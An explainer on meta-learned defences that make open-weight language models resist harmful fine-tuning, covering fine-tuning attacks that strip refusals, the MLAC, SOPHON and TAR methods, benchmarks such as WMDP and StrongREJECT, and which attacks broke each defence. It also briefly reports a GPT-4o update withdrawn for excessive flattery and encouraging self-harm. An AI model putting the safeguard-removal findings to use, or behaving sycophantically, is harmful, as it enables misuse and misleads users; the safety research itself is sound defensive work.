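# Meta-learning and tamper-resistant safeguards in AI models

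## What fine-tuning does to safety training, and what meta-learning is

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a developer trains a model for how it will behave after further training. Researchers first used it to make models that pick up a new task from a handful of examples. More recently they have used it for nearly the opposite purpose, to give AI models safeguards that survive when somebody else trains the model further. A safeguard here is a behaviour or limit that the developer trains into a model to prevent harmful use, and its tamper resistance is how well it holds after someone changes the model's internals. Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A model that learns quickly from a few examples may, for the same reason, need only a few examples to lose its safeguards.

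### Weights, loss and the two kinds of safeguard

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. What it returns depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the text that actually followed. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the weights, L(θ) for the loss and α for the size of the step, one gradient step is

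θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ).

Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to an already trained model with a much smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt the assistant to uses such as legal drafting or a minority language. The arithmetic is the same whatever the purpose, so the same kind of training steps can teach a model to refuse a request or to stop refusing it.

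Most safety training produces a refusal safeguard, which makes the model decline harmful requests that it could answer. The alternative is a knowledge restriction, which makes the model perform badly on a dangerous subject, so that someone who removes the refusal gains little. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a meta-learned defence called TAR and covers both kinds of safeguard. For a knowledge restriction, the developer needs a forget set, data on which the model should do badly, and a retain set, data on which it should still do well.

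The usual measure of a knowledge restriction is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of expert-written questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues used a version with 3,668. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. A developer who restricts a model's knowledge hopes to lower its score towards 25% without changing its scores on general tests. The questions avoid the most dangerous facts and cover their precursors, components and closely related facts, on the reasoning that a model that lacks this knowledge will also lack the more dangerous knowledge. A low score is therefore fair evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, since the model may be unable to combine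 the facts into a plan.

Li and colleagues focused mainly on closed models. They noted that users can restore hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning, and that a company that keeps its weights private can remove the knowledge again before serving the model. A WMDP score at release does not show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the knowledge.

For refusals, many researchers use the StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed after finding that others had exaggerated how well their attacks worked. Earlier tests often counted an attack as a success whenever the model did not openly refuse, even if its answer was incoherent. The StrongREJECT score runs from 0 to 1:

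score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and a second language model grades how specific and how convincing the answer is on five-point scales, which the formula converts to the range 0 to 1. Refusals and useless babble both score 0, while an answer rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores 0.625. Grading the quality of answers matters when someone tampers with weights, because clumsy tampering can leave a model that never refuses but gives useless answers.

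### How little fine-tuning it took

In late 2023, several groups showed that small amounts of fine-tuning removed refusal safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights were private but which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst grade.

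| Data used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a harmless instruction set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a harmless instruction set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps for Llama. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to put the safeguards in. The models became compliant in general and did not merely memorise the ten examples, which did not overlap with the test instructions. Qi and colleagues inferred that this sort of safety training makes relatively superficial changes to a model.

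The results for Alpaca and Dolly, in the lower half of the table, are in some ways more surprising. Both are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, and people who fine-tune on them usually just want a more useful assistant. Fine-tuning on them did much less damage than fine-tuning on harmful data, but it did some damage in every case the researchers tried. They suggest two possible causes but don't choose between them. The model may forget its safety training as it learns other things, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

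They also tried mixing 100 safety examples in with the 100 harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-grade replies fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning. This remedy also requires a company that runs the fine-tuning itself and can insist on including the safety examples.

These models are old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In the experiments of *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were again enough to raise the success rate of harmful prompts above 70% in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that, in five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that a reply opens with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest check in *TamperBench*, tampering with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. They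 could bring every model to a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while preserving at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability.

### Why open weights leave no later chance

A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, similarly notes that the developer of an open-weight model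 can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users but does little about copies already on other people's machines.

Open-weight models also lose other protections. Companies use filters to screen the requests to their closed models and the answers they give, and they monitor accounts for misuse. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can turn off the filter, and nobody monitors how they use the model.

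Hossain and colleagues group defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. The last two kinds need someone in charge of the fine-tuning, so only what the developer did before release can protect an open-weight model. Pre-release defences matter more as models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

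So the developer has one opportunity to influence training that a stranger will do later, with data the developer has never seen. Meta-learning was already a technique for influencing later training.

### Two loops

The standard method comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, and goes by the abbreviation MAML. They wanted starting weights from which a model could learn any of a family of related tasks in a few gradient steps. Training runs in two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop takes a task, starts from the current weights θ, and does a step or a few steps of ordinary training on a few examples, which gives adapted weights θ′. The outer loop then measures how well the adapted model does on fresh examples of the task. It uses the result to change θ, the starting point, and throws θ′ away. With one inner step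 and tasks numbered i, the objective is to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)).

The loss in this expression is measured after fine-tuning, so the starting weights need not be good at any task, as long as a little fine-tuning would make them good at each one. Finn and colleagues say the method trains the model "to be easy to fine-tune". They also describe this as sensitivity, meaning that small changes to the weights should produce large improvements on a new task.

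In one test, the model had to sort images into five unfamiliar classes after seeing a single example of each. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning reached 28.9%, and MAML reached 48.7%.

The expense lies in the outer loop. To know how the final loss depends on the start, one has to follow the effect of the start through the inner step, and that step is itself made of gradients. By the chain rule the outer gradient for one task is

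(I − αH) ∇L(θ′),

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the start. The bracket records how far the endpoint θ′ moves when the start moves. First-order MAML leaves the bracket out, in effect assuming that the endpoint moves exactly as much as the start does, and uses ∇L(θ′) alone. In the image test this shortcut scored 48.1% against 48.7% for the full method, and it made the computation about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of the kind they used are nearly linear over short distances, so that the second derivatives were close to zero anyway.

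*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) confirmed that methods using only first derivatives do well on standard tests and gave some theory for why. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that this approximation introduces a bias into the outer gradient that cannot be removed. Still, the reduction in computation is hard to give up for large language models, and TAR relies on an approximation of this type.

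### The same loops with the aim reversed

A defender can keep both loops. The inner loop becomes a simulated attack, in which the defender fine-tunes the model on a harmful task as an attacker might. The outer loop changes the starting weights so that the attack goes badly. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the difference as one of distance: ordinary meta-learning looks for a start close to the optimum of many tasks, and they look for one far from the optimum of the attacker's. Since a ruined model would also satisfy that aim, the defender adds a term for the retain set. In its simplest form the objective is to minimise

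L_retain(θ) − λ L_harm(θ − α∇L_harm(θ)),

where λ sets how much weight the defence gets against ordinary usefulness.

A model with a single weight θ illustrates this. Its loss on the harmful task is L(θ) = ½(θ − 3)², so it does the task perfectly at θ = 3. The attacker starts at θ = 1 and uses a step size of 0.5. The gradient there is θ − 3 = −2, so one step moves the weight to θ′ = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the loss drops from 2 to 0.5.

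The first-order outer gradient is the gradient of the loss at θ′ = 2, which is −1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the bracket in the exact formula is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This means that moving the start by one unit moves the endpoint by half a unit. The exact outer gradient is therefore 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, which has the same sign as the first-order gradient but half the size.

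Suppose the outer loop descends this gradient, as in MAML, and moves the start from 1 to 1.25. The next one-step attack then ends at a loss of about 0.38 instead of 0.5, so the harmful task has become quicker to learn. The defence uses the same method but flips the sign of the outer update, so that it climbs the gradient. If this moves the start from 1 to 0.75, the attack ends at a loss of about 0.63.

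The agreement between the exact and the first-order gradient is partly luck. With a step size of 1.5, the attacker overshoots, moving from 1 to 4, and again ends with a loss of 0.5. The exact outer gradient is still −0.5, but the first-order one is now +1. A defender who climbed the first-order gradient would move the start towards 3 and help the attacker. Real inner loops are longer and messier, but the example shows that dropping the bracket can change the direction of a step as well as its size.

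The defender faces a worse problem if we return to the step size of 0.5 and let the outer loop run for longer. Suppose it moves the start to θ = −1, twice as far from 3 as before. The harmful loss there is 8, but this high loss gives little protection, because the attacker's first step leads to θ = 1, the old starting point, and the second to θ = 2. Doubling the distance adds only one step to the attack. Each step halves the remaining distance, so to add ten steps the defender would have to start about a thousand times as far away.

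The move also harms the model's useful abilities. If they were at their best at the original start, with a retain loss of ½(θ − 1)², then moving to −1 raises that loss from 0 to 2. Distance alone gives little protection, and the defender needs to make each of the attacker's steps achieve less, for instance by changing the curvature of the loss.

### What a successful defence would have to do

Researchers who proposed early defences chose their own tests, and it was unclear what would count as success. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) proposed four conditions that a model should meet to count as immunized. It assumes that the attacker can run only a limited number of training steps, too few to train a comparable model from scratch.

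The first condition is resistance. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold that the model must not cross. Resistance is strong if no amount of harmful fine-tuning takes the model over the threshold, and weak if crossing it takes many steps, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. Casper and colleagues think that only weak resistance is achievable in practice, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They caution that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that multiplies the number of steps by a hundred may still barely hinder an attacker. By their reading of the evidence, the best existing methods have held for several hundred steps in outside tests.

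Stability, the second condition, requires the immunized model to do about as well on harmless tasks as the original did. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because, as Tamirisa and colleagues observe, overwriting the weights with noise gives excellent tamper resistance. Rosati and colleagues would also fault a defence that made the model easier to trick with cleverly worded prompts.

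The third, generalization, is needed because the defender will not have the attacker's data. At a minimum, a defence built with one sample of toxic text should hold against fine-tuning on a different sample. A stricter version requires the defence to hold across domains, so that one built with toxic text also impedes fine-tuning on answers to harmful questions. The paper leaves open how much generalization is realistic to expect.

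The last condition is trainability, which means that the immunized model should still learn harmless tasks by fine-tuning, in about as many steps as an unprotected model. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still protected against harmful fine-tuning, but they want researchers to test for it. People download open-weight models largely to adapt them, so a defence that prevents this will give many users with no bad intentions a reason to break it.

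Trainability, even if optional, creates the conflict between fast learning and lasting safety. Resistance and stability together require a model to be good at what it does and hard to change in one respect, while trainability requires it to be easy to change in every other respect, including ones the developer never thought of. The model with one weight cannot meet all three requirements. Suppose a harmless task has its best value at θ = 5, and training starts again from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.5. The gradient is −4, so the first step lands on θ = 3, exactly where the harmful task is solved. If a defender moves the starting point back to −1 to hinder the attacker, the harmless task also becomes slower to learn. A real model has billions of weights, so it may be possible to make harmful tasks hard to learn while keeping harmless ones easy. How far this is possible depends on how much of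 what a harmful task requires is also required by harmless ones, and the overlap is considerable for subjects such as virology or computer security.

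## Self-destructing models, the first meta-learned defence

Five Stanford researchers, including Chelsea Finn, a co-author of the 2017 MAML paper, were the first to use meta-learning to defend pretrained models. Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) presented the idea in a workshop paper, *Self-Destructing Models*, and published a fuller version the next year. They worried that a repressive government, for instance, might adapt a published language model to identify dissidents. The usual remedies restrict access to the model, which also shuts out people with good reasons to use it. The researchers wanted a model that a developer could publish openly but that would be hard to adapt for one particular harmful use.

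### Task blocking

"Self-Destructing Models" calls the problem task blocking. The developer has to keep a model useful for the wanted tasks while making a harmful task so hard to learn that an adversary would rather start from random weights. No defence can make the task harder than that, because the adversary can always discard the published weights. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. The paper leaves it to the developer to decide which uses count as harmful.

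A pretrained model normally saves an adversary both data and compute, and the paper measures the two separately. For data, let A(θ, n) be the best accuracy the adversary can reach on the harmful task with n examples, starting from weights θ and trying every training procedure they can afford. With θᵣ for random weights,

data saving = A(θ, n) − A(θᵣ, n).

If 100 examples take the pretrained model to 75% and an untrained one to 62%, the pretrained model gives the adversary a 13-point advantage. A perfectly blocked model would have an average data saving of zero or less across several values of n.

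When examples are cheap and plentiful, even an untrained model may learn the task in the end, and comparing final accuracies reveals little. What the adversary gains from pretraining is then speed. So the second measure fixes a level of performance p and compares the compute C needed to reach it:

compute saving = C(θᵣ, p) − C(θ, p).

Compute can be measured in training steps, arithmetic operations or hours. The savings in compute and data can differ. A model that learns from very few examples, but only after going over them thousands of times, needs a lot of compute but little data. That would not deter an adversary who has a small dataset and some patience. Mitchell and colleagues defined measures for both compute and data but tested only the one for data.

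### How MLAC works

The algorithm is called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). It splits the model into a large body, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and small final layers called heads, which turn those numbers into an answer. One head performs the desired task, and the simulated adversary uses another for the harmful task.

Each round begins with the inner loop. The program copies the body and the adversary's head and trains the copies on harmful examples for K steps, saving the weights after each step (θ₁, θ₂, … θ_K). It then measures the harmful loss of each saved version on fresh examples. It averages these losses so that the defence has to hold throughout the simulated attack, not just at the last step.

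In the outer loop, the program differentiates this average with respect to the original weights, following their influence through the simulated training, and updates the body by

θ ← θ − η∇[L_wanted(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_harm(θₖ)],

where η is the step size. This is the general objective for a meta-learned defence, with λ set to 1, the harmful loss averaged over several steps, and the ordinary loss on the wanted task, L_wanted, as the retain term.

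The program also strengthens the simulated attack by adjusting its starting head and step size to lower the harmful loss, while it adjusts the body to raise that loss. A body trained only against a badly tuned attack might not resist a well-tuned one.

MLAC also prevents the body from raising the harmful loss just by reversing its answers. Suppose the harmful task has two possible answers, and the model always gives the right one a probability of 1%. Its loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer 50%. But an adversary could reverse the answers and have an almost perfect classifier. Before measuring the harmful loss, MLAC therefore fits the linear correction to the outputs that minimises the loss. The correction can swap the two answers, which exposes hidden knowledge, and it can flatten them to 50% each, so the corrected loss never rises above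 0.69. The body can reach that ceiling only by making its outputs uninformative.

### The experiment with biographies

Mitchell and colleagues tested MLAC on a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The desired task was identifying profession, and the harmful task was identifying gender, which stood in for the kind of profiling a state might use against a minority. In the original texts, a model with random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after only ten examples, presumably because of the pronouns. Pretraining therefore offered almost no advantage for MLAC to block, so the researchers made the task harder by replacing every pronoun with "they" or "their".

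The model was BERT-tiny, a miniature version of Google's BERT, a language model that people mostly use to classify text rather than write it. *Which Student is Best?* (2022) lists BERT-tiny as having two layers and 4.4 million weights, compared with twelve layers and 110 million weights for the standard small version of BERT.

After 50,000 steps of MLAC training, the researchers simulated an adversary with 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies. They made 50 attempts to find good training settings and judged each attempt on the full evaluation set, which an adversary with only 20 examples would not have. They repeated the search six times with different samples.

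At every amount of data, the MLAC model learned to identify gender about as well as an untrained model, so starting from it saved the adversary almost no data. The fair comparison is with adversarial censoring, an older method that also trains the body to defeat a gender-predicting head but never simulates fine-tuning. It had no visible effect on the adversary's accuracy. The effects were modest, since the accuracy axis in the researchers' plots runs only from 55% to 80%.

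They also tried inner loops of 0, 4 and 16 steps. Sixteen steps were enough to bring the adversary close to the level of an untrained model, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. The linear correction helped a little on average. The blocked model recognised professions better than an ordinary BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples, which is unsurprising because MLAC had trained it on that task.

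The experiment is good evidence that simulating the attack matters, because the older method had the same aim and also used an adversarial head, yet it failed. It is weaker evidence that a short simulation protects against a long attack, because no adversary in the test had both a large dataset and plenty of time. An adversary with 200 examples soon learns what it can from them, and further training steps probably add little.

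The adversary's biographies also came from the same collection as the defender's, so the experiment doesn't show whether the defence generalizes to other kinds of text. The researchers checked that the model could still do its one wanted task, but left trainability (whether people could fine-tune it for other wanted tasks) to future work.

Scale is a more serious difficulty, and it affects both the method and the use of an untrained network as the standard of comparison. An untrained network can learn something about gender from 200 biographies, but it cannot learn to write a sentence from 200 answers to chemistry questions. BERT-tiny only had to lose a slight advantage at sorting texts into two groups. To bring a large language model down to the untrained level on one subject, the method would have to cancel nearly everything that pretraining contributed to that subject, including the grammar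 and general knowledge that the desired tasks also need.

### SOPHON

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to larger models and to images. The name comes from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which aliens use a supercomputer called Sophon to sabotage science on Earth. The paper's aim was nearly that of task blocking: to make fine-tuning the protected model on a restricted kind of data at least as much work as training a new model, while preserving performance on the original task.

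SOPHON alternates between two kinds of update. The first simulates up to 50 steps of fine-tuning on restricted data, adds up the losses along the way and uses the first-order shortcut to change the starting weights so that the result is worse. The second is ordinary training on the original task, to repair the damage from the first. Deng and colleagues drew a different mixture of common fine-tuning settings for each simulation, instead of training an adversary as MLAC does.

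*Self-Destructing Models* reports that simply maximising the standard loss did not work in trials, because the loss jumped about or the numbers overflowed. For a classifier that gives the right answer probability q, the gradient of that loss with respect to the right answer's score has size 1 − q. The gradient grows as the model gets worse, so the push towards failure is strongest when the model has already failed. The final method instead minimises −log(1 − q), whose corresponding gradient has size q. This gradient is large at q = 0.9 and almost zero at q = 0.01, so training settles down.

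An alternative loss trains the model towards giving every answer the same probability. It needs no labels but is less selective. With labelled photographs of faces, a developer could use the first loss to block recognition of race while leaving other uses of the photographs alone, whereas the second would suppress every classification task on them.

The main test used an image classifier with 54 million weights, trained on ten easy categories of photographs. The restricted task was classifying CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, also in ten categories, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table gives accuracies after 20 passes through the fine-tuning data. Non-transferable learning, in the third row, is an earlier defence that makes a model bad at the restricted task without simulating fine-tuning.

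| Starting point | Original task, before fine-tuning | Restricted task, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 62.7% |
| Unprotected model | 99.6% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% |

Here the adversary would have done much better starting from random weights than from the protected model. With four other network designs, accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at or below about 18%.

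Deng and colleagues also protected a diffusion model, which generates images by learning to remove noise from them. To stop people from adapting it to produce faces, they trained it to predict that noisy faces contained no noise. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on faces, its error was still 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. Its error on its original images rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

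The classifier's protection did not last, however. Under three common variants of fine-tuning, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was climbing by the end of the 20 passes. When the researchers continued training until accuracy levelled off, two variants reached 78.8% and 75.6%, and the third averaged 49.8% with wide variation between runs. One of the two successful variants used the same training algorithm as the simulated attacks, so an unfamiliar algorithm cannot explain the failure. The length of the training is a more likely reason, because the simulated attacks had covered only 50 steps.

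The two successful variants ended 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, though Deng and colleagues estimated that they took roughly ten times the effort. In task-blocking terms, SOPHON had raised the compute needed for the harmful task, but attackers had regained the data saving. The conference's reviewers listed this among their concerns about the paper, noting that an adversary can always train from scratch, so any accuracy above that level is a partial success for the attack.

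### Retests on other images and on language models

SOPHON did worse in an outside test. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared five defences of this family on pairs of image collections, and ran its attacks on CIFAR and a similar collection called STL. The SOPHON model's accuracy on the restricted images began at 24.8%, and the most effective fine-tuning raised it to 72.9%. Protection had also lowered accuracy on the permitted images, to 69.5% compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model. A method designed to undo such defences raised accuracy on the restricted images to 60.1% using only permitted images.

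This problem was harder than the one Deng and colleagues studied, because the two collections contain the same categories of object. The defender had to keep a model good at recognising ships, for example, in one set of photographs and bad at it in the other. The wanted task required nearly everything the restricted task did, an extreme case of the overlap found in virology or computer security. Hong and colleagues found that none of the five defences fully resisted fine-tuning on restricted data.

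Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both methods to a large language model to compare them with TAR. Despite heavy tuning, the SOPHON version scored between 23% and 27% on general knowledge outside the restricted subject, where guessing would score 25%, so its resistance to tampering was useless. The MLAC version remained usable, though weakened. Its score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 31.2% before fine-tuning attacks to an average of 50.6% after them, while its chemistry score rose only from 29.9% to 33.6%. These results come from researchers proposing a competing defence, but the researchers also identified a specific fault in reversing the attacker's loss, which made the first few steps of the simulated attack go badly and left the later ones almost unhindered.

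## TAR, meta-learned safeguards for an open-weight language model

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, applied meta-learned defence to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta. The model has eight billion weights, about 1,800 times as many as BERT-tiny. Tamirisa and colleagues posted their paper in August 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR the next year.

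In the paper's threat model, the developer releases a model with a built-in safeguard. An attacker with full access to the weights then fine-tunes the model within a limited compute budget (500 steps, for example). As in the conditions of Rosati and colleagues, this budget is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. The threat model excludes attacks that only use prompts to trick the model. A safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if it holds against a broad range of strong attacks.

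Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model to restrict each of three kinds of knowledge (biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity) and another to keep refusing harmful requests. They did not try to combine all four safeguards in one model.

### An initial safeguard, then simulated attacks

TAR has two stages. In the first, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For the knowledge restrictions, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method of their own called random mapping. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment, which is the model's internal state at that point. Random mapping assigns each word a fixed list of random numbers. It then trains the model so that, on text from the forget set, the internal states line up with these random lists. With h for the internal state and r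 for the random list, the quantity to minimise is

1 − |cos(h, r)|,

which is 0 when h and r lie along the same line and 1 when they are at right angles. The developer adds the ordinary loss on the retain set.

Random mapping alone lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back up to 61.6% on average.

The second stage, tamper-resistance training, is the meta-learned part. Tamirisa and colleagues describe it as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's weights instead of its input. It minimises

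λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights a simulated attacker gets by fine-tuning the starting weights θ, and E for the average over simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model still behaves as the developer wants. The two λs set how much each term counts. In the simplest meta-learned defence, the first term is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, whereas TAR lets the developer choose some other measure of what the attack achieved.

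The retain term has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ − h₀‖².

L_LM is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The second part is the squared distance between h_θ, the model's internal states on that text, and h₀, its states on the same text before the second stage began. This penalises changes to these states even where they have little effect on the predicted next word. Tamirisa and colleagues found that including the second part helped preserve general ability.

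One round of training goes as follows. The program picks one of several simulated attacks, which differ in their data and settings, and runs it for 64 steps from the current weights. At intervals along the way, for example after every fourth step, it stops to measure the tamper-resistance loss on forget-set text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. It uses the same batch of text at every stop, which makes the measurements less noisy, and computes the gradient of the loss at each one. It then throws away the attacked weights, goes back to the starting weights and applies the average of those gradients there. In the same update it adds the gradient of the retain term, so the starting weights change by

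θ ← θ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain),

where g_TR and g_retain are the two gradients and η is the step size. For the knowledge restrictions the program ran 750 such rounds, or about 48,000 simulated steps.

Measuring along the path saves much computation. A 64-step attack passes through the weights that an 8-step or 20-step attack would have reached, so a single run can replace separate attacks of many lengths. The program also uses the first-order shortcut, despite the risk of pushing the starting weights in the wrong direction, because differentiating through 64 steps of training may not be feasible for a model with billions of weights. Even with the shortcut, the researchers needed eight large graphics processors and had to accumulate the gradients one at a time to save memory. They list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation.

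### Why reversing the attacker's loss failed

The attacker's loss is cross-entropy, −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the actual next word. MLAC reversed a loss of this kind. But when Tamirisa and colleagues tried the same in TAR's outer loop, the loss rose only in the first few steps of the simulated attack, which would barely delay an attacker.

Part of the trouble is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose the program measures the attacker's loss at four points. Losses of 40, 2, 2 and 2 average 11.5, while four losses of 11 average 11. A defence that maximises the average would therefore favour the first path, even though the attacker has recovered by the second measurement. Reversing cross-entropy also causes the instability that Deng and colleagues analysed.

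TAR's outer loop instead maximises entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is. If the model gives probability pᵢ to word i, its entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one next word and highest when every word is equally likely. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 words and word fragments, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. Since no point on the path can exceed that value, the average gets close to it only if entropy is high at nearly every point. Tamirisa and colleagues found that, by the end of the 750 rounds, entropy was high along the whole simulated attack. They describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value, whereas the reversed loss had only raised its starting point.

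The lack of a limit can't be the full explanation, however, because the attacker still recovered quickly in the paper's reported comparison, where the researchers had capped the reversed loss. Under a cap of 11.76, the path of 40, 2, 2 and 2 would average only about 4.4, so the defence no longer gained from one huge early loss. A further reason may be that a model can have a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, and a few steps of training may correct confident errors. High entropy requires the model to spread its probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The paper does not test this explanation and presents the advantage of entropy mainly as an observation.

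More recent work suggests that the reversed loss fails because of how it interacts with a simulated attack. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained small language models from scratch without simulating attacks, and regularly interrupted the training with a step that raised the loss on medical text. In this setting, reversing the loss gave a better balance between resistance and general performance than any of the six alternatives they tried, including maximum entropy. The comparison used models with 113 million weights and a single fine-tuning run for each setting, and the advantage seemed to persist at 224 million weights for the objectives they retested. One difference is that ordinary training continued between their suppression steps and could repair damage to other abilities. Another is that their method has no early attack steps on which the effect could concentrate.

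In TAR, the flattening persisted in attacks much longer than the simulated ones. During a 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, equivalent to giving the right word a probability of about one in 1,100. With LLMU, which restricts knowledge without simulating attacks, the loss fell far enough in under 20 steps for the model to regain its hazardous knowledge. The researchers acknowledged in a later version of the paper that TAR's results varied more between runs after the first 500 steps.

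### Results for restricted knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models with 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other two, and repeated each attack three times. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The table also includes results for LLMU, which was the best of four knowledge restrictions that do not simulate attacks for all three restricted subjects.

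| Accuracy (%) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, no defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| WMDP, TAR before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| WMDP, TAR after attacks, average | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| WMDP, TAR after the most effective attack | 68 | 38 | 36 |
| WMDP, LLMU after attacks, average | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| MMLU, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| MMLU, TAR before attacks | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

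On average, TAR protected the models far better than the other methods. After the attacks, its chemistry and cybersecurity scores were within four points of guessing, whereas the attacks had undone most of what LLMU achieved. The biosecurity model also withstood two attacks that used hazardous biology text from a collection absent from its training, scoring 24% afterward, compared with 65% to 72% for the four other methods. This is some evidence of generalization in the sense of Rosati and colleagues, at least between different collections of text on one subject. The researchers had no comparable extra collection for chemistry or cybersecurity, so those models faced two fewer attacks.

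The biosecurity results varied widely between attacks. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the score at or below 30%, but six raised it above 50%, and the most effective reached 68%, almost the score of the undefended model. All six differed from the simulated attacks in their training method or settings. An attacker can try several approaches and keep the best result, so for this model the worst case is more informative than the average, and in the worst case the defence failed. The chemistry and cybersecurity models did better, as even the most effective attacks restored only about half of the undefended models' accuracy above random guessing.

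Tamirisa and colleagues also chose the attacks while developing the defence. They settled on many of them early and added others that broke intermediate versions of TAR. The resulting set was harder than a casual selection would have been, but they had also improved TAR over several rounds against some of the attacks they used to evaluate the final version.

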